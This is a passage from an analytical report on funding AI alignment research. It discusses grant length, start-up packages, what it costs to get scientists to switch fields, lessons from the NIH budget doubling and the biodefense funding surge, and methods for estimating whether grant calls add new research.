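Short grants also reduce how much a funder spends on projects that fail. Suppose a funder likes ten projects that each cost $200,000 a year. Funding all of them for three years would cost $6 million. Funding each for one year and then the best three for another two would cost $3.2 million, leaving enough to try 14 more projects for a year each. This is a strong argument in a young field, where nobody knows which methods will work.

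It depends, though, on a year being long enough to show which projects are promising, which is doubtful for a theorist stuck on a hard proof or a group that spent six months recruiting. It also depends on the funder still making grants at the end of the year and having money for the best three. If the program ends after one round, the funder has paid for the trials but can't use what it learned from them.

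Small grants are also quicker to approve. Open Philanthropy expected a proposal and a short video call to be enough for most small grants, while larger ones needed more discussion. For its Challenge Fund, the AI Security Institute planned to take two to four weeks to review an expression of interest, about two weeks to help with the full application and up to four weeks to decide, so an applicant could have an answer in eight to ten weeks. That speed is very useful to someone who already has a team and only needs computing, but it usually makes no difference to when a new doctoral student arrives.

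### Start-up packages for new professors

A university normally gives a new professor a start-up package, which pays for her first students and equipment before she wins any grants. The packages Open Philanthropy offered in 2025 had no standard length, because its two-year limit applied to single projects.

Funding a new professor's startup package is probably the best way to fit a one-time grant to a long academic career. A $600,000 package, for example, might pay for two students for three years, while the university pays the professor's salary, perhaps for decades after the package runs out. A department undecided between two candidates might also prefer the one who brought her own funding.

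The timing suited some candidates better than others. American universities make many of their faculty offers between February and May. A candidate comparing offers in April 2025 could have applied, but a decision in August would have come too late to influence her choice. Someone planning to enter the job market that autumn could have told every department that the money was already approved. An annual program with decisions each September would have served both groups in later years.

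Open Philanthropy accepted applications even from people who thought they might go into industry. This cost it little, since it would presumably pay for a new laboratory only if the applicant took the university job. It also let applicants with a company offer compare that offer properly with the university job.

It is harder to judge what difference grants for start-up packages made. The most likely applicants already planned to work on alignment, so the money might not have changed their research topic. It could still have helped some of them get faculty jobs, or led them to choose those jobs over joining a company. But a university might also offer a smaller package of its own, so that part of the grant would only save the university money. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published how many start-up packages it funded, so outsiders can't tell which of these happened more often.

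### Making the money last longer

A funder can lengthen a grant without spending more by supporting fewer people. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year, $1 million pays for five people for two years or two people for five years. Only the five-year option can pay for complete doctorates, but five people would produce results sooner, which matters more to a funder who expects powerful AI within a few years.

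A larger grant can make hiring harder if it doesn't also last longer. After overheads, a $5 million grant from Schmidt Sciences leaves about $4.5 million for research. Over three years that would pay for about 15 people, so a professor with a laboratory of six would have to more than triple its size and then find new money for everyone when the grant ended. The professor could avoid this by spending much of the grant on computing or sharing it with other laboratories. Open Philanthropy's four-year grant to Princeton was better suited to students.

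A cheaper option is to guarantee a student's funding without paying for all of it in advance. Suppose a grant covers the first two years of a doctorate, and the funder promises $300,000 for the remaining three if the professor can't find the money elsewhere. If professors find it for 70 percent of students, the promise costs the funder an average of $90,000 per student. The funder could still end a failing project after two years, because the guarantee would apply to the student, not the project. But it would have to set money aside, which might be difficult for a government department with an annual budget.

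Paying for many more doctorates risks producing more graduates than there are jobs. After the US government doubled the NIH's budget around 2000, many young biomedical researchers struggled to find permanent positions. Alignment graduates may have an easier time as long as AI companies are hiring.

Fellowships avoid some of the delays because they go to people who already have a place to work. OpenAI's 2024 fellowship was for students already enrolled, so nobody had to wait for the next admissions round. OpenAI also hoped to pay the money for computing directly to the student, so she could decide how to use it. But after a year she would have depended on her supervisor's funding again and might have had to return to the supervisor's subject. A fellowship for the rest of the doctorate would have given her more freedom.

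OpenAI's new fellowship fits a semester's leave. Applications closed on 3 May and OpenAI planned to notify winners by 25 July, seven weeks before the start. That is enough notice for a student to arrange time away, but not for most professors to find someone else to teach their courses. Fellows have to produce a paper, benchmark or dataset by February, which will be much easier for those who arrive with a half-finished project than for those trying alignment for the first time.

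Independent institutes can offer salaries closer to those of companies, and they can hire in any month because they don't have to wait for an admissions round or a tenure committee. That is one reason funders have recently made large grants to new institutes. Open Philanthropy also accepted applications from institutes in its 2025 call, although it set a higher bar for new organizations and expected to spend longer checking them. Institutes usually can't award doctorates, so they still depend on universities to train many of the people they hire.

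Institutes are also easier to close. If an institute's main funder loses interest, its whole staff may have to find other jobs within a year. A tenured professor who took up alignment in 2025 can lose every grant and still keep her salary, her office and the right to work on the subject, though she may have no students to help her.

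## How other sciences responded to surges of targeted funding

A professor with that kind of security still has to want to work on alignment, and she can usually apply for money to continue her present work instead. Nobody seems to have measured how much funding it takes to persuade a machine learning researcher to switch topics, but economists have measured this for biomedical scientists. Some other sciences have also been through rapid funding growth like that in alignment now.

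### The price of a change of direction

NIH awards most of its grants through open competitions, in which scientists choose their own topics, but it also issues calls that set money aside for particular topics. NIH staff told the Harvard economist Kyle Myers that they used these calls partly to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where NIH had no active grants. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), Myers used the calls to estimate how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics by a given amount.

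If changing subject cost nothing, scientists would crowd into whichever competition paid better, until the odds there became so poor that it no longer did. When one competition goes on offering its applicants more than another, something must be keeping people out. Let *c* be the cost of entering a competition and *w* the award an applicant can expect, allowing for the chance of losing. Then

*c*₁ − *c*₂ = *w*₁ − *w*₂

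The difference in applicants' expected winnings therefore shows the difference in the money and effort they need to enter. In biomedicine, they may need laboratory equipment that costs more than $100,000 apiece and time to learn a subject.

Myers measured distance by comparing the wording of each call with that of each scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that gives more weight to rare terms. A shared term that appears in one document in 10,000 counts 100 times as much as one that appears in one in 100, provided the two documents being compared use both terms equally heavily.

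Myers looked at 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call. The scientist applied in only about one pair in 1,800, or 5.5 in 10,000. In one version of his model, a call one standard deviation closer to a scientist's work raised her chance of applying by 17.5 in 10,000. One standard deviation more money raised it by 4.1 in 10,000. (A standard deviation is a measure of the typical spread, here between calls or between scientists.)

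His main result is that scientists need about four times as much expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation further from their earlier work. He gave examples to show that this is a short distance.

| Earlier project | Unusually close next project | Average next project | Unusually distant next project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing Zika vaccines in monkeys | Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys | A DNA vaccine for monkeys against a relative of HIV | A method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses |
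| How a company's size affects drug discovery | The advantages of size in drug research | Experience and alliances in drug research | How Medicare affects drug research |

For the virologist, switching from the dengue vaccine to the vaccine against the relative of HIV is a move of one standard deviation. If she has a 25 percent chance of winning $400,000 a year for the dengue project, her expected funding is $100,000 a year. To persuade her to switch, a call for the other vaccine would have to offer expected funding of at least $400,000 a year. That would take a guaranteed grant of the usual size or, at 25 percent odds, a grant of $1.6 million a year.

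NIH's targeted awards were only about 9 percent larger than open awards in the same area and period, which helps explain why most of the response came from scientists whose work was already close to the funded topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1 percent for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

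The Alignment Project's average applicant could expect 7.5 percent of £450,000, or about £34,000. An economist with a 15 percent chance of an ordinary £300,000 grant could expect £45,000 by staying in her field. If Myers's estimate applied to her, a call one standard deviation away from her work would have to be worth £180,000, or a 40 percent chance of AISI's average award. A strong applicant might have had that chance, but few economists could have known in advance that they did. It was much cheaper for AISI to pose a problem closer to her work, as it did with the question built on Carroll's contract theory.

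The fourfold figure is probably too high for many machine learning researchers, because someone who moves from analyzing medical scans to studying deception in language models can keep her programming tools and rent the same chips. But an NIH scientist's main alternative was another NIH grant, while a machine learning researcher may have an offer from a company whose computing budget is far larger than the whole call. Attracting her could therefore take a lot of money even if she could learn the subject in a month.

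Scientists may also have neglected some NIH topics because they found them dull or unpromising, in which case part of the money compensated them for working on an unappealing topic rather than for moving away from their earlier work. The American Council on Science and Health's *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* pointed out that the method also assumes that scientists who use the same words do similar science, so relabeled projects will look like changes of direction. If there were many of them, real changes cost even more than Myers estimated.

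Paying scientists to change topics may still be worthwhile. A 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation cost an extra $1 million a year, and found the costs and benefits of targeted and open research "quite similar". By 2020, Myers thought that targeted calls might more than repay their extra cost because more productive scientists pursued them. Before applying, applicants to targeted and open competitions had each published roughly 17 papers as first or last author, on average. Afterwards, the targeted group averaged 10.3 and the open group 9.0.

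These are counts of papers, so they don't show whether the targeted calls solved the problems NIH cared about. They do suggest that a call can attract people who could get money elsewhere, though it's reasonable to worry that calls in a new field like alignment won't.

### How good the work is after a large move

In *The pivot penalty in research*, Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after researchers change direction, using about 26 million papers published between 1970 and 2020, as well as patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with those its authors had cited before. They measured the size of the change, or pivot, as one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 0 if the authors cite the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if the lists have no journals in common.

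For example, a researcher's earlier papers might cite medical imaging journals 30 times and machine learning journals 40 times. Her new paper cites machine learning journals 40 times and psychology journals 30 times. The pivot is

1 − (40 × 40) / (50 × 50) = 0.36

where each 50 is the length of one list treated as a vector, √(30² + 40²).

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 percent most cited in its field and year. Among recent papers, 7.4 percent of those with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2 percent of those with the largest. This gap appeared in nearly every field and had grown over five decades. A funder who cared only about hits would prefer the largest pivots only if they valued a hit on the new topic more than three times as highly as one on the old topic.

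Researchers may change subject because their old work is going badly, in which case they might have written weak papers anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that pushed or pulled people into new subjects, including the retraction of a paper that other scientists had relied on and the COVID-19 pandemic, when researchers from all over science started writing about the virus. COVID-19 papers were cited unusually often, but those by researchers who had moved furthest from their earlier work still did worse than those by researchers who had stayed closer to it.

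The pandemic is the more useful comparison for alignment, because the researchers who moved into pandemic research had an urgent reason and a large audience, and these still didn't make up for a lack of background. But many of their papers came out within a year, and a physicist who spends five years on alignment might do much better with her tenth paper than her first.

In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside reviewer of an earlier version praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also suggested that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain part of the result, and questioned measuring distance by journal instead of by field.

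That last problem is worse in machine learning, where a paper on recognizing cats and a paper on models that deceive their evaluators may cite work from the same few conferences. Bergemann and Morris would probably appear to have barely moved. If the penalty comes from a lack of expertise, that is good news for AISI's approach, although its economists could still make wrong assumptions about AI systems.

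Citations also measure what other researchers found useful, which may not be what a funder wants. A modest paper that rules out a bad way of testing AI systems could be worth more to AISI than a highly cited paper on medical scans. The pivot penalty is a reason to expect less from newcomers' early work, but a funder has to weigh that against how few people are working on the problem.

### Higher pay instead of more research

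A funder can also try to outbid experienced people's current employers. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, the economist Austan Goolsbee (1998) warned that much of the money may then go to higher pay for the same work. He pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries and that the number of trained scientists can't grow quickly. If the government wants more research from them, it has to compete for their time.

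Using US survey data, Goolsbee found that scientists' and engineers' pay rose when government research spending rose, especially in defense-related work. Aeronautical engineers and physicists got large increases. Mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, whose work had little to do with defense, didn't get the same increases, according to Virginia Postrel's column *Rerouting the pork barrel*. This difference makes it less likely that pay was simply rising across the whole engineering profession.

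Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of what research spending achieves might be 30 to 50 percent too high, according to his abstract on the blog Growth Matters (2009). For example, if spending rises by 10 percent and researchers' pay by 3 percent, the amount of research time rises by only 6.8 percent (1.10 ÷ 1.03 = 1.068), so measuring the growth in dollars overstates it by almost half. Companies that get no government money also have to pay the higher wages, and may do less research as a result.

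AI companies set the general level of pay for machine learning researchers, and alignment calls, such as the Alignment Project's £27 million, are too small to raise it much. Money spent on computing can't raise researchers' pay, and alignment groups buy too little computing to affect its price. This problem should therefore be smaller for a university call that pays for postdocs and rented chips than it was for the defense programs.

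The danger that funding raises salaries without adding research is greater among the few hundred people who can lead alignment projects. If two new institutes bid for the same research director, her salary may double without the field gaining a director. The raise helps the field if it keeps her from leaving for a company's product team, but it adds no research if she would have stayed in alignment anyway.

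Over a longer period, higher pay should attract more people into training. Romer (2000), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*, argued that the US government had taken this for granted, subsidizing companies' demand for scientists without asking whether universities would train more of them. Alignment has a similar problem because it has too few mentors, and raising senior researchers' pay does little to fix that.

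### Microbiologists and the anthrax letters

In the autumn of 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. From 2003 the Bush administration allocated about $1.5 billion a year to NIH for research on bioterrorism, including work on the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. In March 2005, more than 750 microbiologists published an open letter in *Science* complaining that this program was drawing research away from germs that mattered more to public health.

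According to UCSF (2005), the signers cited a 41 percent fall since 2001 in the number of grants for research on model microorganisms unrelated to biodefense (species that microbiologists study to learn how microbes work in general). Down To Earth's *Obsessive compulsive funding* reported a 27 percent fall between 1998 and 2005 in grants for research on germs that weren't potential weapons. It also reported that more than half of the scientists working on bacterial and fungal pathogens had signed. Miller's *NIH scientists criticize agency* reported that another 77 scientists, all employed by NIH, had made similar criticisms.

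NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, rejected the letter's conclusions. It replied in *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) that NIH would have received $1.5 billion less in 2003 without the biodefense money. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, said the money was new and hadn't come out of other programs. According to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*, he added that other government departments would have spent the money if NIH hadn't, and that much of the research would also help against natural threats such as pandemic influenza.

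Both sides could have been right, because Fauci was talking about budgets and the microbiologists about research. Congress can appropriate $1.5 billion in a year, but training several hundred experienced bacteriologists takes longer. If some existing bacteriologists switched to anthrax for the funding, work on other bacteria would shrink even though nobody had cut its budget.

The count of grants doesn't prove that this happened. Rejections could have risen for other reasons, and the number of applications on each kind of germ would help separate the two explanations. Some of the shift may also have been relabeling, as with nanotechnology. The signers counted grants that referred to agents such as anthrax. A microbiologist who already studied a harmless relative of the anthrax bacterium had good reason to start mentioning anthrax, and her grant would then have been counted with the anthrax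 grants even though her experiments hadn't changed.

Alignment calls can't drain machine learning in this way, because companies and other agencies pay for most AI research, whereas NIH supported a large share of American microbiology. A funder who thinks AI is advancing too fast might even welcome researchers leaving projects that make models more capable.

Small neighboring subjects are more likely to lose researchers. Someone who knows how to attack AI systems could study either computer security or hidden goals, so a large call for one could leave the other short of people. Within alignment, Open Philanthropy starred 8 of its 21 topics, which may have drawn some researchers away from the other 13. A funder would notice such shifts only if it tracked what its applicants stopped working on.

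### The doubling of the NIH budget

The biodefense money arrived near the end of a much larger increase in NIH's annual budget, which the US government raised from about $14 billion in 1998 to $27 billion in 2003. Growth then nearly stopped, and by 2007 rising research costs had reduced the budget's purchasing power by 10.9 percent. The increase went to biomedical science as a whole, so it shows little about steering researchers between topics, but it does show how a field is affected when a fast increase in funding ends.

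Freeman and Van Reenen (2009), in *What if Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?*, examined NIH's standard grants to individual scientists. The totals below combine their figures for first-time applicants and scientists NIH had funded before.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 20,483 | 24,702 | 29,221 |
| Awards | 6,327 | 7,450 | 6,061 |
| Success rate | 31% | 30% | 21% |
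| Success rate, first-time applicants | 23% | 21% | 15% |
| Success rate, previously funded applicants | 35% | 35% | 24% |

NIH made fewer of these awards in 2006 than in 1998, although its budget was about twice as large. One reason is that it had increased the average new award from about $217,000 in 1997 to $360,000 in 2006.

Applicants also kept coming after the growth stopped. The number of scientists applying to NIH rose from 19,724 in 1998 to about 25,000 in 2003 and roughly 34,000 in 2006, according to figures in AuntMinnie's *NIH navigates perfect storm in 2006*. Universities had hired people and started buildings while the budget was growing, and the buildings took years to finish. Medical schools invested $3.2 billion in research facilities between 1990 and 1997, $5.4 billion from 1998 to 2002, and $9.5 billion from 2003 to 2007, after the boom was over, according to a survey that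 NIH cited. They then needed grants for the people working in the new buildings.

Some scientists blamed the falling success rates on NIH's large initiatives. NIH's director, Elias Zerhouni, disagreed, pointing out in *NIH in the Post-Doubling Era* (2006) that the most prominent initiative, the Roadmap, took only 1.2 percent of the budget. In slides from October 2006, he attributed the decline to rising demand and a shrinking budget. Demand for grants had nearly doubled since 1998 and the cost of each grant had risen by almost 40 percent, while the budget had lost 5 percent to inflation since 2003.

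Freeman and Van Reenen explain the trouble with a model that economists use for investment in factories. If *K* is the number of researchers in a field, *I* the number who enter in a year and δ the share who leave, then

*K*ₜ = *I*ₜ + (1 − δ)*K*ₜ₋₁

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 percent leave each year. It needs 50 newcomers a year to stay the same size. If a funder wants it to grow steadily to 2,000 in five years, it needs 290 newcomers in the fifth year, 200 to grow and 90 to replace those who leave. If it then stays at 2,000, it needs only 100 in the sixth year. Openings for newcomers fall by about two-thirds even without a budget cut, when people are already training to fill them.

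Slower growth makes the drop smaller. If the same expansion is spread over ten years, the number of newcomers needed is 195 in the last year of growth and then falls to 100. Slower growth may also be less disruptive. Freeman and Van Reenen assume that disruption grows faster than the expansion causing it, so building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. If each year's disruption rises with the square of the number of researchers added that year, the ten-year plan causes half as much disruption in total as the five-year plan.

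Young researchers bore most of the harm at NIH. During the doubling, the number of postdocs in the biological sciences grew by 18 percent and the number of full-time senior faculty in the life sciences grew by 13 percent. About three-quarters of postdocs in the 1970s went on to academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20 to 30 percent of the larger group in the 2000s to get academic research positions. In a shorter account, *Be Careful What You Wish For*, they also warned that scientists who fear losing their laboratories may choose manageable, fashionable topics that reviewers are likely to support.

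The benefits are harder to find. The number of biomedical papers American laboratories published each year kept growing at about the same steady rate as before. The papers may have been better, or there might have been fewer without the extra money, so this doesn't show that NIH wasted it. Freeman and Van Reenen thought a more gradual increase would probably have achieved more.

Alignment funding is growing much faster than NIH's budget did. Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building are on track to rise about sixfold in two years, whereas NIH's budget took five years to double. Zurek estimates that more than 2,000 people are finishing training programs in 2026, and they are entering a field that depends heavily on one funder. If that funder's giving merely stopped growing, many of them could face the same sort of squeeze as the postdocs of 2004.

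Jobs at AI companies would protect the researchers more than they would protect alignment, because many of those jobs would be in product development.

Alignment groups also have fewer buildings to fill, and a laboratory that rents computing can cut that expense the month its grant ends. But experiments on large models may be impossible without that computing, so a group could keep all its staff and still have to drop its main project. NIH applicants responded to their own funding shortage by writing more proposals. By 2007, the average new award had taken 2.1 submissions, up from 1.7 in 2003. If alignment funding levels off, applications may likewise jump because researchers are trying to keep their groups going, and a funder could easily mistake the increase for new interest in the subject.

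## How to tell new research from redirected research

To find out whether a call led to new research, a funder has to estimate what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). That estimate has to include the people the winners hire. If a professor would have studied deceptive language models anyway, but the postdoc she hired with the grant would otherwise have gone to work for a bank, only the postdoc's work is new.

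### What to add and subtract

A simple formula for a call's additionality is

*A* = *F* − *B* − *D* + *S*

*F* is the alignment research that the grants pay for, and *B* is the part of it that would have happened anyway. *D* is other alignment research that the call displaces, for example when a winner hires someone from an alignment group that then can't fill the post. *S* is the extra alignment research that unsuccessful applicants do because of the call.

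Suppose a call pays for 100 researcher-years. The winners had already planned 40 of them and would have found the money elsewhere. Another 15 come from people who left other alignment groups, which didn't replace them. Researchers from subjects such as robotics supply 30, and people who would otherwise have left research supply 15. Rejected applicants spend another 10 researcher-years, beyond the 100, on the ideas they proposed instead of their old subjects.

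| | Researcher-years |
|---|---|
| Alignment research the grants pay for (*F*) | 100 |
| Would have happened anyway (*B*) | −40 |
| Other alignment research displaced (*D*) | −15 |
| Extra alignment research by unfunded applicants (*S*) | +10 |
| Additional alignment research (*A*) | 55 |
| Shown separately: research on other subjects given up | 40 |

Of the 55 researcher-years, 40 came out of other subjects, so research as a whole has grown by only 15. The table lists those 40 separately instead of subtracting them, because an alignment funder may not mind the loss to other subjects.

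To estimate *B*, an evaluator has to look at the whole laboratory. If a relabeled project frees up salary money and the professor uses it to fund another alignment student, the call has still added alignment research.

The result also depends on when the evaluator counts. If a grant only speeds up a study, so that two students finish in two years what one would have finished in four, the laboratory is two researcher-years ahead of where it would have been after two years. If both students then move on to other subjects, the difference is zero after four years.

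Funders know *F* from their own records, but they have to estimate everything else.

### Winners and near-misses

Two proposals with almost the same score are probably about equally good. If only one wins a grant, any later difference between the two applicants is probably due to the grant.

In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren found that a standard NIH grant, worth about $1.7 million, led to only about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent. They attributed this to the fact that scientists who were turned down for an NIH grant often found other money. The study therefore compared an NIH grant with the applicant's next best option, which was often another grant.

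That is the right comparison for estimating *B*, but it can miss a call's benefit. Suppose AISI funds Alice's project and narrowly rejects Ben's, and Coefficient Giving then funds Ben. Both do alignment research, so comparing them shows no effect. But if both would have applied to Coefficient Giving without AISI's call, and it could have funded only one of them, the call added a whole project. This problem is smaller if Coefficient Giving had enough money and staff time for both.

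Rejection can also change what people do. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared NIH applicants whose scores fell within five points of the funding line. Among those who stayed active, applicants who narrowly missed funding published 3.6 more highly cited papers over the next ten years than those who narrowly won it. The study found no significant sign that scores bunched on one side of the line, as they might if reviewers had adjusted scores to get their favorites funded.

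Some of the weaker near-miss applicants may have given up, which would make the rest look better. But if rejection motivates people to work harder, near-miss applicants don't show what the winners would have done without the call, since nobody would have been rejected.

Comparing applicants near the funding cutoff also provides little evidence about grants far above it. If a funder's best grant went to a newcomer whom every reviewer rated highly, no applicant who narrowly missed funding is comparable to her.

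### What applying does by itself

The formula's last term, *S*, could be large if people change direction just because they applied. Some evidence for this comes from *The important thing is not to win, it is to take part*, in which Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin studied SINERGIA, a Swiss National Science Foundation program for teams from more than one institution. Their data cover 775 scientists and 255 applications from 2008 to 2012. The foundation funded 45 percent of the applications.

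The study matched each applicant with a scientist at a Swiss university who hadn't applied but was similar in seniority, other grants, earlier publications and several other characteristics. It then compared how much each group changed between the five years before the application and the five years after. It compared winners with losers in the same way.

| Outcome | Effect of applying | Further effect of winning |
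|---|---|---|
| Papers published | +43% | +3%, not significant |
| Average impact factor of the journals | +7% | +3%, not significant |
| Citations per paper | −33% | +9%, not significant |
| Journals cited for the first time | +36% | −3%, not significant |
| Chance of publishing with a co-applicant | +19 points | +17 points |

Applying seems to have mattered much more than winning, except for collaboration with co-applicants. Ayoubi and colleagues think citations fell because scientists entered fields where nobody knew them yet. In support of this, they found that applicants had started citing journals further from their earlier reading than non-applicants had. Winning made no significant difference to that distance.

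*It's not the winning but the taking part that counts* (Ayoubi, Pezzoni and Visentin, 2018) suggested that publicizing calls more widely could be as efficient as increasing the money. If that were true of alignment, sending calls to more mailing lists would be a cheap way to get more research.

The 43 percent looks too high, though. On average, applicants published 32.5 papers in the five years before and 37.6 in the five years after, while non-applicants went from 30.6 to 30.4. That is a gain of about 16 percent relative to non-applicants. The larger figure comes from a model that uses logarithms, so a scientist who goes from ten papers to five counts as much as one who goes from a hundred to fifty. In that model, 0.25 of the 0.43 comes from non-applicants publishing less, and the other 0.18 from applicants publishing more.

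A scientist who is about to retire, move abroad or become a dean will soon publish less, and has little reason to apply for a large team grant. Matching on past publications can't detect such plans. A reader raised a similar objection in a comment on the 2018 article, and Ayoubi and colleagues replied that they had compared people who were as similar as possible and run further checks. In the paper, they accepted that selection might have exaggerated the effects, but not reversed their direction. That seems reasonable, at least for the move into new fields.

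SINERGIA also differed from most alignment calls. Its applicants were mostly established professors, and on average they asked for 1.67 million Swiss francs. The foundation required little paperwork, so applicants spent most of their effort on the science. A 1,200-word expression of interest to AISI takes much less thought than a SINERGIA application and probably changes fewer people's plans. But AISI turned down about 740 applicants. If only one in 20 of them did a year of alignment research they wouldn't otherwise have done, that would add 37 researcher-years.

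A funding call can redirect even the applicants who don't win. This is a serious problem for near-miss comparisons, because both winners and losers applied. If the call persuaded every applicant to move into alignment, comparing winners with losers would show no effect, even though the call had caused every move.

### The Alignment Project's 60 winners and 41 others

The AI Security Institute shortlisted 101 proposals for the Alignment Project and funded 60, so it could compare the winners with the other 41. Suppose it checks three years later and finds that 70 percent of the winning teams have published alignment research, compared with 40 percent of the others. (Both rates are invented.) The gap is 30 percentage points, and its standard error is

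√(0.7 × 0.3 / 60 + 0.4 × 0.6 / 41) ≈ 0.097

The 95 percent confidence interval is 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap, or roughly 11 to 49 points.

If the grants caused the gap, 18 of the 60 teams published alignment research only because they were funded. The grants totalled £27 million, or £1.5 million for each of those 18 teams. But the interval runs from 7 teams to 29, so the cost per added team could be from about £0.9 million to £4.1 million. A smaller effect would be hard to detect, because if the rates were 55 and 40 percent, the interval would run from −5 to 35 points and include zero.

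The interval accounts only for chance. The bigger worry is that AISI chose the winners because they looked likely to succeed. In the following example, the grants have no effect on anyone.

| | Winners | Shortlisted but unfunded |
|---|---|---|
| Share of teams with alignment experience | 75% | 25% |
| Experienced teams that later publish on alignment | 85% | 85% |
| Newcomer teams that later publish on alignment | 25% | 25% |
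| All teams that later publish on alignment | 70% | 40% |

The gap is still 30 points because more of the winners had already been working on alignment. This is a realistic danger because AISI prefers teams with relevant experience. An evaluator could remove the bias in the example by comparing experienced teams only with each other, and newcomers only with newcomers. But reviewers also judged things that an evaluator can't easily measure, such as how good the idea was.

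Other biases make the grants look less useful than they were. The 41 unfunded teams had worked with an AISI expert for several weeks, and AISI had told them they could revise their proposals for a later round. Some may have gone on to do alignment research because of that help.

It isn't clear that all 41 were near-misses. The number is 101 minus 60, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) hasn't said what happened to each proposal. Some teams may have withdrawn or failed the financial checks. AISI has since described the round as "over 60 projects", so one or two of the 41 may have received money later.

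Publication is an imperfect measure of success. The AI Security Institute accepts code, simulations and prototypes as well as papers, and its funders can restrict publication in some cases, so a team that built a useful tool but published no paper might count as a failure. Winners also have to deliver something to be paid, so a paper written during the grant doesn't show that the team will keep working on alignment afterwards. Checking what each team was working on a year after its grant ended would be more informative.

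If AISI kept its reviewers' scores, it could compare the 20 lowest-scoring teams it funded with the 20 highest-scoring teams it rejected. These teams should be more alike, but with the same invented rates the interval would widen to between 1 and 59 points.

A lottery among borderline proposals would be better. If a funder drew 20 winners from 40 borderline proposals in each of three rounds, it would have 60 winners and 60 losers separated only by chance, and the interval for the difference between them would be 13 to 47 points. AISI has run only one round, but several funders could agree on the same rules and pool their results. A lottery still wouldn't measure any effect that applying had on both groups.

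### How researchers' papers change

An evaluator can also measure how much a researcher's research topic changes after a grant, for example by comparing the wording of earlier and later papers. This doesn't require data on rejected applicants.

Estimating a call's effect on what researchers study requires comparing the winners with another group. Suppose alignment rises from 10 to 40 percent of the winners' papers, while over the same years it rises from 10 to 25 percent among similar researchers who never applied, because the subject has become more popular. The call could then explain only 15 points of the winners' 30-point rise.

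Relabeling existing work as alignment can make the shift in research look larger than it is, while economists who apply their old methods to an alignment question will seem hardly to have changed direction. Evaluators could remove the titles, abstracts and introductions from papers, then ask readers who don't know who won a grant whether the experiments or proofs address anything specific to alignment. If each of AISI's 60 teams wrote five papers, the readers would have 300 to review, plus a similar number from the comparison group. The work would be tedious, but a £27 million program could afford it.

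Timing is harder to account for. A researcher who uses a robotics grant to do early alignment work will seem to have changed subject before the call had any effect. And a two-year project that began in early 2026 may still be producing papers in 2029.

The most important change may also not appear in a professor's own publications. If she already worked on alignment, her subject will stay the same even if she used the grant to hire two people from particle physics. The evaluator also has to follow the people she hired and find out whether they would otherwise have joined another alignment group.

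### Asking applicants

It would be easier to ask applicants what they'll do if they don't get the grant. The AI Security Institute did something close to this in its expression of interest. It asked applicants to explain why their organization needed the money to do the research, and required them to declare any other funding.

Applicants have an incentive to say that they need the grant, so a funder would get more honest answers if it asked about this on a separate form and promised that reviewers wouldn't see it.

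The funder could then use the rejected applicants to check how accurate the answers were. Suppose 80 percent of all applicants say they would drop the project without a grant, and a year later the funder finds that only half of the rejected applicants who said this did so. Of 60 winners, 48 would have given the same answer, and a fair guess is that about 24 of them would have dropped the project without the grant. This assumes that winners and rejected applicants predict their own behavior equally well, which may not be true, since winners may have had better chances of finding other money.

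Researchers may be more candid when no real money is at stake. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) offered academics imaginary grants of different sizes and lengths and asked how each would affect their research strategy. With larger grants, they put more emphasis on expanding existing projects and less on new directions. Larger and longer grants also made them less concerned with speed but had no apparent effect on how much they cared about accuracy.

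Expanding an existing project is fine for an alignment funder if the project is already about alignment. Otherwise, a larger grant may just pay for more of the old subject under a new name. The imaginary grants don't show how often this happens, because the academics chose how to spend the money but didn't say what they would do without it.

### Totals for the whole field

Total counts of alignment papers or researchers avoid some of these problems. When a researcher moves from one alignment group to another, the total doesn't change, so the call isn't credited with adding a researcher. The totals also include rejected applicants who pursue their ideas anyway.

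*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) provides useful counts, although it mainly examines whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people. It covers 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model classified each paper by its title and abstract as mainly about safety, ethics, reliability or none of these.

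| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |
| Share of accepted papers | 0.5% | 6.4% |

The conferences almost tripled in size. If safety's share of papers had stayed at its 2020 level, there would have been about 99 safety papers in 2025, so general growth explains only about 65 of the 1,248 extra papers. The rest came from the increase in safety's share.

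The large 2025 calls can't explain much of this rise. NeurIPS, the biggest of the ten conferences, closed submissions that May, when Open Philanthropy was still assessing applications and AISI hadn't yet opened its call. Earlier grants may have helped, but over the same period chatbots became famous, AI companies built up their own safety teams, and researchers got access to much more interesting models. A total can't show how much each contributed.

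The total also depends on how the evaluator defines safety research. Silva counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety, but put robustness and uncertainty in narrower or already deployed systems under reliability. A professor who studies robustness could move her next paper from reliability to safety by adding a sentence about misalignment to the abstract. Some of the rise may therefore be relabeling, especially since the language model saw only titles and abstracts.

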